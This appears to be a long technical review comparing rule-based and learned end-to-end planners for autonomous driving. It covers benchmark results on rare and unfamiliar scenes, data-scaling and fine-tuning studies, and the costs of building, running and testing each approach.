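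The gap to the teacher, PDM-Lite, has since closed on this benchmark. *ROSE-Drive* gives an end-to-end model called AutoMoT additional skills for tasks such as passing an obstacle. The combined system scores 97.7, against 97.0 for PDM-Lite, and completes 92.7 percent of routes without an infraction, against 92.3. The developers revised the skills using results from the same benchmark, so neither system was tested on unfamiliar scenes. On Longest6, which they did not use for the revisions, the skills raised AutoMoT's score from 25 to 52.

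Bench2Drive scores also depend on how the tester treats slow driving. Wang and colleagues cite a model that scores 65.9 under one accepted protocol and 73.9 under the other.

### What changes when the scene is unfamiliar

Bench2Drive uses the same types of scene in training and testing. Fail2Drive, the benchmark from Gerstenecker and colleagues, measures how systems perform when the scenes change. It has 100 pairs of short routes and 17 new types of scene. The routes in a pair differ in only one feature, so a difference in score should come from that feature. Entrants may pretrain on general images and text but may not train on the altered scenes.

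The scores below are the harmonic mean of the driving score and the percentage of routes completed without an infraction, so a system scores well only if both are high.

| System | Input | Familiar | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and laser scanner | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
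| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Exact positions | 96.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

The high score in the last row belongs to PDMLite-F2D, a version of PDM-Lite that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended by hand to solve the new scenes. They also use it to check that a scene is solvable, whereas *Beyond Infraction Scores* measures each scene directly. The score shows only that engineers can write rules for 17 new scenes once they know what the scenes are. Nobody has reported how the original PDM-Lite does on them.

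PlanT 2.0, the learned planner that is given exact positions, leads the learned systems on familiar routes but loses the largest share of its score on altered ones, where it falls behind TransFuser++. At roadworks, it had learned to react to the cones. When the researchers removed them but left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. A single mailbox on the centre line made it swerve as if it had reached a construction site, although the mailbox was not in its way.

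TransFuser++ showed the opposite pattern, scoring 33 at ordinary roadworks and 0 when the main warning sign was missing. In other scenes, the error was in perception. When a car was parked at an unusual angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often estimated its angle as the one used in CARLA's standard scenes, though TransFuser++ sometimes got past the car anyway.

How much the four strongest learned systems lost depended on what the scene required:

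| What the scene requires | Average change |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar response, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians | −53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | −33.6% |
| Braking for an unfamiliar object, such as an animal | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant, such as roadworks beside the road | −4.4% |

In the scenes where an object blocks the whole road, the object disappears after 60 seconds, so the right response is to stop and wait. IDM would do this by default, provided perception reports the obstacle. The same behavior leaves a rule-based planner stuck behind the van. The learned systems often kept driving. SimLingo also collided in 87 percent of runs in which pedestrians were walking along the lane ahead. Its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

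### Human ratings of paths in real footage

CARLA's images are computer graphics, and its altered scenes reflect what their designers thought might go wrong. Tests on recorded footage avoid both problems. However, the main ones so far include no rule-based planner, so they measure how well learned systems do but not whether rules would do better.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* consists of 20-second segments of rare scenes, which people picked after an automatic search. Each segment has video from eight cameras, the car's motion and a simple command to go left, right or straight. The dataset has no object list or map for a planner like PDM-Closed to use.

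Waymo's researchers argue that fixed scoring rules fail in such scenes. The NAVSIM score needs the position and future movement of every road user to calculate collisions. These are hard to define for the flock of birds on the road in one of Waymo's scenes, because a flock has no clear outline and its birds scatter. NAVSIM also penalises leaving the road and braking hard, either of which may be the right response when a scooter falls in front of the car.

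Trained raters therefore judge the paths. For each scene, a rater picks the moment when the problem becomes visible, selects three different five-second paths, at least one of which must be good, and rates each from 0 to 10. A path loses two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

The rater feedback score measures how close a system's path comes to one of the rated paths:

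score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the larger of two ratios, the sideways distance from the rated path divided by the permitted sideways distance, and the same ratio lengthways. For a car travelling at 11 m/s or more, the permitted distance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. After five seconds it is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways. The system gets its best score from any of the three paths, averaged over the two times.

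Suppose a rater gives 10 to a path round the van. A system that is 1.2 metres to one side of that path after three seconds scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 at that point. If it is within the limit after five seconds, it scores 10 at that point and 8.2 overall. The minimum score is 4, and a path far from all three rated paths gets it whether the path leads to a crash or is a sensible manoeuvre that the rater did not select.

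The published 2025 entries scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The lowest score came from a small network with three front cameras. The highest came from Poutine, which builds on a vision-language model and was trained by reinforcement learning with the rater score as its reward. It was therefore optimised for the test metric, much as PDM-Closed's formula matches nuPlan's. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 8.06 for their own planner, VMA, the best result so far.

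Sun and colleagues doubt that these numbers mean safe driving. They checked, in 151 of Waymo's scenes, whether a system's path added a danger that the expert's path did not. It did in 65 percent of scenes for their reconstruction of Poutine, 53 percent for VMA and 51 percent for RAP, another end-to-end planner. Even among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40 percent added a danger.

Those percentages should be read with care, because the raters were told to note every plausible risk and the 32 kinds of "threat" include driving that is merely poor. Collision risks alone still appeared in 17 percent of Poutine's paths and 9 percent of RAP's, which is a lot for planners whose scores are less than a point from the best.

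### Hazards edited into ordinary footage

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to add a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface, to ordinary nuScenes recordings. It tested seven learned planners on the original and edited images, with all other inputs unchanged. In 78 to 92 percent of the 3,181 edited scenes, the planned path went into the danger area. On average the hazard moved the path by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres.

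The edits seem sound, since 163 of the 168 that people inspected passed. But the car's recorded speed came from a drive with no hazard, and many planners rely heavily on the speed reading, as the blank-image test on VAD suggested. Part of the failure may therefore be the driving by inertia described earlier rather than an inability to recognise the hazard.

### When the reasoning and the path disagree

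Vision-language-action models can write out their planned actions, which might help in scenes that need interpretation. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested this on KITScenes LongTail, a thousand recorded scenes that include road closures, accidents and roadworks. In one scene, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed ahead, so it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its path went straight on at the same speed.

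For ten models, at least one stated action differed from the path in 50 to 97 percent of scenes. This count is strict because one mismatch in steering or acceleration is enough. Between 50 and 77 percent of individual actions matched.

When a system's text and path differed, the text was usually better. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of vehicle motion to convert the stated actions directly into a path, and eight of the ten systems improved. The two strongest planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, did better with their own paths.

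Their scale gives 10 for driving like the expert, 7 for the right path at the wrong speed, 4 for a safe path that ignores the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash, with deductions for discomfort. Alpamayo 2 had the best average, 5.06, and UniAD scored 3.29. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Three of the four driving models with reasoning beat all three without it, but the fourth, AutoVLA, did not, scoring 3.13.

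The written reasoning probably isn't responsible for the lead. When the researchers hid Alpamayo 2's reasoning from the part of the model that produces the path, its score went from 5.06 to 5.10. The other three driving models' scores also changed little. Newer networks and more training data would explain the lead at least as well.

### What a five-second path leaves out

All these tests on real footage are open-loop, so they don't show how a system recovers from its mistakes or how other drivers react to it. Waymo's researchers chose that design because simulating camera images realistically takes too much computing. In the van scene, a system that will pull out once the oncoming car has gone may plan the same path for the next five seconds as one that will wait forever, and the two would get the same score.

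Wagner and colleagues applied their score to SimLingo's driving in Bench2Drive scenes and compared it with closed-loop results. The correlation was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation in closed-loop scores. For plain distance from the expert's path, the correlation was −0.45, negative as expected.

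## How much data and fine-tuning does a learned policy need for rare scenes?

Learned systems do best on the kinds of scenes they were trained on, so an obvious way to improve them on a rare scene is to train them on more examples of it. Developers can include these examples from the start or add them later by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specific data set. Either way, someone first has to find the examples.

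### How much driving it takes to find rare scenes

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* contains about 12 hours of situations with a frequency below 0.03 percent. If that were a share of driving time, collecting them would take 12 / 0.0003 = 40,000 hours of driving. One car driving eight hours a day would need almost 14 years.

However, the 0.03 percent figure is a share of distance. Waymo's researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. An automatic filter picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, or one mile in 3,100. Cars tend to move slowly past roadworks and crashes, so these scenes probably take up a larger share of driving time. If cars pass through them at half the average speed, the share of time is twice the share of distance, and the 40,000 hours fall to 20,000.

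The 12-hour figure is also uncertain, because 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to 22 hours. With 22 hours and a 0.03 percent share of time, the search would take about 74,000 hours. All these estimates are in the tens of thousands of hours.

Collecting examples of a single kind of rare scene takes even longer. The 0.03 percent covers 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, debris on the road and special vehicles. If a category makes up a tenth of that 0.03 percent, collecting 12 hours of examples would take about 400,000 hours of driving.

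### What more ordinary driving achieves

A developer could also record more driving of all kinds and expect the recordings to include rare scenes. Scaling studies test part of this idea by measuring how a model's error falls as its training data grows.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple end-to-end policy on between 16 and 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's own recordings. They measured how far the policy's predicted position after three seconds was from the human driver's. On a scale where the error after 16 hours of data is 1, they fitted

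error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The first number is the lowest error this model could reach, even with unlimited data of the same kind. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.58, so more of this data could remove at most another 7 percent of it. The second column below gives their estimates of the extra driving needed. The third shows how much of that driving would be rare scenes, assuming they make up 0.03 percent of it.

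| Further cut in error | Extra driving (hours) | Rare scenes in that driving (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 1 |
| 3% | 29,000 | 9 |
| 5% | 273,000 | 82 |

Even these figures are probably too low. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error level that actually took 8,192 hours.

The lowest error a policy can reach depends on the model as well as the data. A version with 31.5 million parameters matched the best error of the 18.4-million-parameter version with about 3,000 hours of driving, 63 percent less data than the smaller one needed.

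The gains were also uneven. Lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the data and improved the most. Lane changes, at 3 percent, improved more slowly, and improvement in turns began to level off near 8,192 hours. By then the average error was 0.88 metres in lane keeping, 1.54 in lane changes and 1.73 in turns. Lane changes are about a hundred times as common as all of Waymo's rare scenes together, so performance at a crash site probably wouldn't improve more than lane changes did.

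In closed-loop tests, the policies stopped improving much earlier, at 256 hours of training data. They drove two simulated highway routes with little traffic, and the distance they covered before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre. Larger planning networks and altered training images did not help. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the compounding errors of imitation learning.

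Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a similar split between open-loop and closed-loop results with more data. Working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they used up to 4 million recorded demonstrations, totaling over 30,000 hours. Open-loop path error fell in proportion to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.188, so each doubling of the demonstrations cut the error by about 12 percent. Closed-loop performance followed no such law, and across 100 reconstructed scenes, safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

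Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for closed-loop driving. It used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. As the amount of computing used for training increased, training loss fell as a power law and closed-loop results improved. The results may differ from those of the other two studies partly because Waymo's model receives a map and a list of road users, so unrealistic simulated images cannot affect it. Waymo's data set is also more than ten times as large as the other two, and includes roadworks, road closures and emergency vehicles.

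In the same study, the best model size grew with training compute to the power 0.63. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 4.3 times as large, while the amount of data should grow more slowly. For equal compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, leaving far more compute for training on additional data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more examples to learn less common behaviour. However, their scaling law describes average loss, and rare scenes contribute very little to that average.

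*Effective Frontiers* (2026), a general theory of learning, helps explain why random collection is so inefficient. It assumes that there are separate patterns to learn and that the k-th most common has a probability proportional to k^(−α). The error of a large enough model is then proportional to D^(−(α − 1)/α), where D is the amount of data. At α = 2, doubling the data removes 29 percent of the error. At α = 1.2, where rare patterns make up more of the total, doubling removes only 11 percent, and the reduction approaches zero as α approaches 1. The exponent that Zheng and colleagues measured would correspond to an α of about 1.23, although the theory is not about driving.

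### Adding examples of one kind of scene

Collecting examples of a specific scene is much more efficient. Zheng and colleagues picked two scene types that their policy handled badly and added examples of each, while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations.

| Scene type | Training examples | Average path error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change at a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
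| Side road to main road, on a highway | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

The second type initially made up 0.03 percent of the data, which is as rare as Waymo's scenes. Adding 1,926 examples of it cut its error by a quarter. According to the power law for the whole data set, the same cut would take about 4.5 times as much data of every type, or 7 million more demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the law describes average error, but the numbers of added examples differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

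Some unfamiliar scenes may need no examples of their own. In another test, Zheng and colleagues removed from the training data every example of going round an obstacle at highway speed. A policy trained on 50,000 other demonstrations did worse in these scenes than in similar ones it had trained on, but when it was trained on 2 million, its error there was lower than in some of the similar scenes. They conclude that the policy had combined its examples of driving fast with its examples of going round obstacles slowly. A policy might handle a van in the lane this way, but probably not a police officer's gesture, unless something similar appears elsewhere in the data.

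### Fine-tuning on work zones

Ghosh and colleagues ran the most detailed fine-tuning experiment on real rare scenes, using dashcam footage of work zones from ROADWork4D. They started with OneVL, a vision-language-action model that was trained on NAVSIM and plans the next four seconds from one camera image and the car's own motion. They fine-tuned it on 3,732 scenes, about 31 hours of driving, by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They tested on 16 images from each of 512 other work zones.

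Fine-tuning reduced the average path error by 42 percent, from 1.390 to 0.808 metres. The error four seconds into the path fell from 3.33 to 2.03 metres. The average sideways error fell by the largest proportion, from 0.31 to 0.11 metres. At roadworks, a sideways error of 30 centimetres can make the car hit a cone.

Written reasoning made little difference across three versions of OneVL. One output a path directly, one wrote out its reasoning first, and one reasoned in internal numbers without producing text.

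| Version | Error before fine-tuning (metres) | Error after fine-tuning (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 1.390 | 0.808 |
| Written reasoning | 1.547 | 0.824 |
| Internal reasoning | 1.525 | 0.804 |

Before fine-tuning, the version with written reasoning repeatedly generated text saying that no objects in the scene needed attention while the car was passing work-zone equipment. With one written explanation per training image, its error after fine-tuning was 0.879 metres. Ghosh and colleagues needed about five explanations per image to reduce the error to 0.824 metres.

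#### How many scenes and cities

Much smaller sets gave most of the benefit. With only the 1,689 scenes that had also passed the group's checks for closed-loop simulation, the error was 0.827 metres. With only the other 2,043 scenes, it was 0.847 metres. Combining the two sets more than doubled the number of scenes in the first but reduced the error by only about 2 percent.

Scenes from Los Angeles alone achieved about four-fifths of the error reduction from all 1,689 scenes, bringing the error down to 0.943 metres. They also improved predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities. Adding more cities lowered the error to 0.824 metres with ten cities, after which the gains levelled off. Each added city also brought more scenes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The extra cities mainly improved predictions of the path more than 1.5 seconds ahead, where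 the car has to anticipate a lane shift.

Some of the first large gain may have come from adapting to dashcam images rather than from learning about roadworks. OneVL had trained on images from NAVSIM's cameras, which differ from dashcams in position, lens and picture quality. Fine-tuning it on the same number of ordinary dashcam scenes would show how much of the gain came from this adaptation.

#### The closed-loop result

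The OneVL test is open-loop. For a closed-loop test, Ghosh and colleagues trained the planner PlanTF on the 1,689 work-zone scenes that passed their checks. Training on scenes from all 17 cities raised PlanTF's score from 17.7 to just under 24.0, which Diffusion Planner scored without work-zone training. PDM-Closed scored 53.0, more than twice as high as either.

PlanTF's driving changed more than its score did. Training on one city made it drive much further and leave its permitted lanes more often. Adding other cities corrected some of that, but it still did worse on collisions and lane discipline than before the training. Copying human drivers improved its progress more than its steering through the site, which compounding errors would explain.

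OneVL and PlanTF differ in input, size and training, so the experiments do not show how much of an open-loop gain carries over to closed loop. But about 1,700 examples were not enough to bring this imitation planner close to a rule-based planner that used none.

### Ways to collect rare scenes

Searching a fleet's logs gives the most complete data, since every scene includes footage from all the car's cameras and a record of its exact motion, but it requires a fleet that drives millions of miles. Waymo's search also relied on labels from its own detection, tracking and prediction software, combined with hand-written criteria and language models that accept images. If the software fails to detect an unusual object, the filter may miss the scene that would be most useful. *WOD-E2E* partly makes up for this by including a category of scenes that people chose by hand.

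Dashcam videos cost far less to collect and come from many more places. ROADWork4D has 35 hours from 17 cities, more than all of *WOD-E2E* by any count. But it is difficult to measure positions from the video of a single moving camera. Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on nuScenes recordings, where the true positions are known. It reconstructed 43 percent of scenes from the video alone and all of them when street-level photographs were added. The scenes were still 3 to 9 metres from their true place on the map, which can put a car in the wrong lane. A dashcam also records nothing beside or behind the car.

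#### Generating the missing camera views

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-generating network to fill in the missing side and rear views. The system estimates the car's motion from the front video and works out which parts of the scene each missing camera would have covered. The network then generates the rest, so some of the content in the side and rear views is invented.

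The researchers fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that takes four camera views. They tested it in closed loop in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed recordings. All the fine-tuned versions were trained on the same 10,000 randomly chosen drives, and all but the first were also trained on rare scenes.

| Fine-tuning data | Average score (0 to 1) | Collision rate |
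|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Random drives only | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Plus NVIDIA's rare scenes, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Plus NVIDIA's rare scenes, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Plus NVIDIA's and Waymo's rare scenes, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Generated side views worked almost as well as real ones, which suggests that ordinary front-camera video could become useful training data. Most of the improvement came from the random drives, which account for 0.182 of the 0.214 points gained with generated views and for most of the fall in collisions. The rare scenes added the other 0.032 points and removed the remaining collisions. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 18 events, so those remaining collisions may be only two cases.

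#### Practising on hard cases

Reinforcement learning can get more out of scenes that developers already have. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GRAVA*, train a vision-language-action model with eight billion parameters on the cases it sometimes gets right. The selection works as follows:

1. The model plans once in each of 102,861 NAVSIM training scenes. In 26,151 of them, its path scores below 0.9 out of 1.
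2. It tries each of those scenes eight more times. In 14,398, at least one attempt reaches 0.9.
3. The developers keep scenes that also have an attempt below 0.8 and a standard deviation of at least 0.10 across the eight scores. This leaves 4,676 scenes for training.
4. After a round of training, they repeat the selection. One later set had 6,464 scenes and shared only 1,995 with the set before it.

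Within each scene, training makes an attempt more or less likely according to

advantage = (score − average of the eight scores) / their standard deviation

Suppose the car waits behind the van in seven of eight attempts, scoring 0.5 each time, and passes it safely in the other, scoring 1. The average score is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so passing gets an advantage of about 2.6 and waiting gets about −0.4. If the car waited in all eight attempts, the scores would all be the same and the model would learn nothing from the scene.

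This stage raised GRAVA's NAVSIM score from 82.1 to 90.5. The team also tested GRAVA on an internal collection of 50,000 clips with blocked routes, road hazards and places where the car must borrow another lane. People had marked whether the car should pass each important object or wait behind it. GRAVA's rate of correct choices rose from 69.8 to 92.3 percent, and its overall score rose from 73.1 to 90.1. Progress rose by less than three points, so the gain came mostly from choosing correctly between passing and waiting.

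Before training on the 4,676 scenes, GRAVA trained on 2.2 million questions and answers about driving scenes, and then on human drivers' paths from 62,111 scenes. Without the questions and answers, its final NAVSIM score was 79.8. The reward in the NAVSIM training was the NAVSIM score, so the model was optimized for the same metric used to evaluate it. The internal clips are not available for others to check.

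The selection also leaves out the hardest cases, the 11,753 scenes where none of the eight attempts reached 0.9. Those scenes had no good attempt to reinforce. If a policy never tries to go round a crash site, it needs a human example, a hand-written suggestion or many more attempts before this kind of training can help.

### Does training on one kind of scene harm others?

*OpenLongTail* provides the clearest measurement. It added Waymo's rare scenes, with generated side views, to NVIDIA's, and scores rose in three of four categories and fell in the other.

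| Test scenes | NVIDIA's rare scenes | NVIDIA's and Waymo's |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 0.662 | 0.689 |
| Uncommon vehicles | 0.717 | 0.765 |
| Work zones | 0.935 | 0.950 |
| Complex intersections | 0.747 | 0.699 |

The collision rate at complex intersections also rose from zero to 12.5 percent, probably one collision in eight scenes. The score there fell by a similar amount with real side views, from 0.743 to 0.691, so the generated images did not cause the drop. The developers attribute it to adding Waymo's data, which has few intersections with a person directing traffic or lanes marked out by cones. Many of NVIDIA's intersections have these, so such scenes became a smaller share of the training data. The sample is too small to measure the harm, but an effect in this direction is plausible because training minimises the average error over the whole mixture of data.

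Other experiments mostly leave open whether training on rare scenes makes a policy worse at ordinary driving. Zheng and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so the added examples replaced others, but they report errors only for the two scene types that gained examples. Ghosh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on work zones. Someone would have to run the fine-tuned OneVL on ordinary driving to find out whether it now swerves at a cone standing harmlessly beside an open road. They did find a slight drawback to varied training data, since the model trained only on Los Angeles did a little better there than the one trained on all 17 cities.

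### What a rule-based planner needs instead

PDM-Closed needs no recordings of human driving to handle a new scene. An engineer has to find out why it fails and write the missing code. For a van in the middle of the lane, the engineer would add a candidate path through the oncoming lane, a check for oncoming traffic, and an exception to the penalty for driving there. One failed run can be enough to reveal all three, whereas the learned policies above needed hundreds or thousands of examples. Gerstenecker's team extended PDM-Lite in this way for *Fail2Drive*.

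Engineers still need recorded or simulated scenes to test each new rule. For example, an exception that lets the car pass a parked van must not also make it pass a queue at a red light, and engineers can only check this with a varied set of vans and queues. They can take these scenes from the data used to train learned policies, and they may need far fewer to find a bad rule than to train a network.

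Perception also needs training data. In an afternoon, an engineer can write a rule that a row of cones closes a lane. The rule works only if the car's detector has trained on enough cones, in enough kinds of weather and light, to find them.

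## What does each approach cost to build, run and check?

A rule-based planner needs few driving examples, but engineers have to write its rules, and most designs rely on a detailed map. An end-to-end policy replaces much of that work with training, but its failures are harder to explain. Researchers have measured how long many planners take to run, but developers rarely publish engineering hours, map budgets or validation costs. Much of the evidence on those points is therefore arguments from companies that sell one of the designs.

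### Writing and tuning rules

When Dauner and colleagues tuned IDM, no single target speed suited every scene. Each value made the car either drive aggressively or make too little progress in some scenes. PDM-Closed therefore tries five target speeds at every step, which removes one setting but requires a scoring function with its own weights.

New rules can also conflict with old ones. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million. Most pairs never apply in the same scene, but engineers have to find the ones that do. For example, the penalty for driving against traffic keeps PDM-Closed safe on an open road but traps it behind the van. Ghosh and colleagues wrote an exception to this penalty for their planner, RAD. Engineers have to test any such exception in every other kind of scene where traffic stands still.

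*CaRL* argues that writing rules for each scene type, as PDM-Lite's developers did, works for CARLA's small set of scene types but is unrealistic for the long tail of rare scenes. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured how engineering hours grow with the number of scene types.

Language models may reduce the work of writing rules. In *REINS* (2026), a language model writes the rules before the car drives. On a simulated highway, the planner then takes under a millisecond to look up the two or three rules that apply, while a conventional solver that checks every rule takes about 5 milliseconds per step. Generating the rules with two other language models hardly changed the driving. However, a highway has far fewer possible conflicts than a city street.

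### Maps

A high-definition map records lanes, kerbs and junctions in fine detail. PDM-Closed takes its candidate paths from the map's centre lines, and Dauner and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. Someone has to survey the streets and keep the map current, but public figures for the cost per kilometre are scarce. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance chips and software, uses a crowdsourced map, according to its *Compound AI* (2025). *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) notes that Tesla uses no high-definition maps.

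Rule-based planners do not always need an expensive map. PDM-Closed used only OpenStreetMap in the work-zone test and still outperformed the purely learned planners. Even an expensive map helps little in work zones, because a crew can move the cones overnight.

### Labels and training

The perception part of a modular stack learns from images in which people or software have marked the objects. An end-to-end policy can in principle learn from recorded driving alone. Camera-based networks still seem to benefit from labels, however. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, trained one network to plan and, at the same time, to draw a map, predict the movement of road users and predict which areas they would occupy. They then left out one task at a time:

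| Task left out of training | Collision rate | Average path error (metres) | Planned points off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.57 | 0.32% |
| Map drawing | 0.16% | 0.53 | 0.71% |
| Movement prediction | 0.60% | 0.86 | 4.05% |
| Occupancy prediction | 0.64% | 0.82 | 4.19% |

The planner did not use the outputs of these tasks, so the tasks must have helped by improving the image features that all parts of the network share. These are open-loop results on nuScenes, a small data set. A policy trained on far more driving may need fewer labels.

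Software can also produce some of the labels. To train LAD, a planner based on a small language model, Ghosh and colleagues used a larger one to generate 1.2 million questions and answers about nuPlan scenes.

PDM-Closed needs no computing for training. One CaRL training run takes a week on eight graphics processors, or 1,344 processor-hours, and costs about $2,700 at an assumed rental price of two dollars per processor-hour. The cost is low because CaRL is a tiny network that receives exact positions. The CaRL paper also notes that slow simulators and long training times prevent an automatic search for good settings, so learned planners need hand-tuning too.

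Commercial end-to-end developers do not publish comparable figures. Wayve (2026), a London company that builds such systems, announced a $1.2 billion funding round, but that money pays for much more than training.

### Time per decision

The table shows how far a car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels while its planner makes one decision. The PDM-Closed figure comes from Dauner and colleagues, and the others from Ghosh and colleagues. A token is a word or part of a word.

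| System | Time per decision | Distance travelled | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 12 ms | 0.2 m | A6000 graphics card |
| LAD, no text | 43 ms | 0.6 m | A6000 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 50 ms | 0.8 m | A6000 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91 ms | 1.4 m | Different test machine |
| LAD, up to 10 tokens of text | 102 ms | 1.5 m | A6000 |
| LAD, up to 40 tokens of text | 222 ms | 3.3 m | A6000 |
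| DriveVLM (vision-language model) | 410 ms | 6.2 m | Orin in-car computer |

The timings in the table are not comparable, so they do not show that the rule-based planner is slower than the networks. *CaRL* compares several planners on one machine and reports 104 milliseconds for PDM-Closed, 107 for PlanTF, 138 for Diffusion Planner and 14 for CaRL. PlanTF took nine times as long in that test as in the table. Ghosh and colleagues start timing when the map and road users are already in vector form, and differences in how much input preparation each team includes may explain much of the gap.

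A planner with simple rules can still be slow. Much of PDM-Closed's computing time goes to its 15 candidates. Without the sideways shifts it needs 55 milliseconds, and plain IDM needs 27. Adding candidate paths around the van therefore also adds computing time.

A planner's slowest decisions can also take much longer than its average. In an ordinary 15-second scene, the hybrid planner in *SAH-Drive* averaged 108 milliseconds per frame and PDM-Closed averaged 91. But the hybrid planner's slowest frames took about a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres.

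#### What planner timings leave out

A real car also has to process its camera images. *Commit2Drive* (2026) timed each stage of a camera-based model on a desktop graphics card. One decision took 260 milliseconds, of which perception took 190 and the planner 33. When a hand-written rule replaced the language model's part of the decision, the total fell to 217 milliseconds. A car using PDM-Closed would also need perception, so the choice of planner may have little effect on the total time.

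Whether the delay matters depends on the scene. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² takes 37.5 metres, which leaves 2.5 metres, or 167 milliseconds, for the decision. PDM-Closed and LAD with ten tokens would be fast enough, but LAD with 40 tokens would not. If perception takes another 190 milliseconds, none of the systems in the table would stop the car in time without braking harder. For a parked van visible from 60 metres, half a second of delay makes almost no difference.

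Written reasoning adds the most delay. When LAD's reasoning grows from 10 to 40 tokens, each extra token adds about 4 milliseconds. At that rate, a 100-token explanation would bring a decision to nearly half a second. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates independent parts of the reasoning in parallel, which is three to four times faster.

### Finding a fault

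To find out why a modular car hit the van, engineers can replace one module's output with the correct values and run the scene again, as Huawei's team did with Kyber-E2E. If the car now passes the van, the replaced module was at fault.

An end-to-end network can display similar outputs, but they may not explain the plan. PARA-Drive's planner doesn't use its map, movement and occupancy outputs, so they can be switched off while driving, which helps make it 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. For the same reason, a correct box around the van on the engineer's screen doesn't prove that the planner took the van into account.

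Rule-based and end-to-end systems also need different repairs. An engineer can change the rule that kept PDM-Closed behind the van, then compare the old and new versions scene by scene. To fix a network, developers add examples and retrain it, which can change its behaviour in any scene, as the *OpenLongTail* results at complex intersections suggest.

### Testing again after a change

Either kind of change requires a new round of tests. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) measured an average of 27 seconds to simulate one nuPlan scene on a single processor core, and 1.8 seconds in its own faster simulator. At those speeds, the 1,118 scenes of Val14 would take about eight and a half hours on the single core, or 34 minutes in the faster simulator.

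Tests of end-to-end policies take longer because the simulator has to draw camera images. In *Commit2Drive*'s tests, one step of simulation and planning took about 0.55 seconds. At 20 steps per simulated second, a 15-second scene would take 164 seconds, and 1,118 such scenes would take about 51 hours on one graphics card. A company can run many machines at once, so computing is probably a smaller expense than finding good test scenes and investigating the failures.

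The tests can contain errors. Weng and colleagues found that under an established nuScenes test, the human drivers' paths appeared to collide 0.38 percent of the time. The test ignored the direction the car was facing and divided the road into squares half a metre wide. After they corrected both faults, the rate fell to zero.

### Why good results on common scenes say little about rare ones

Suppose engineers test a planner on 1,118 scenes drawn at random from ordinary driving, where 0.03 percent of scenes are rare. The chance that the test contains no rare scene is 0.9997^1118, or 71 percent, so a planner that fails in every rare scene could still pass.

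To be 95 percent confident that a planner fails in fewer than 1 percent of rare scenes, engineers need to test it on about 300 independent rare scenes without a failure. Finding 300 by random selection would mean searching a million scenes of ordinary driving. The result would also apply only to the mix of rare scenes tested, so the planner could still fail at most crash sites if crash sites were a small part of that mix.

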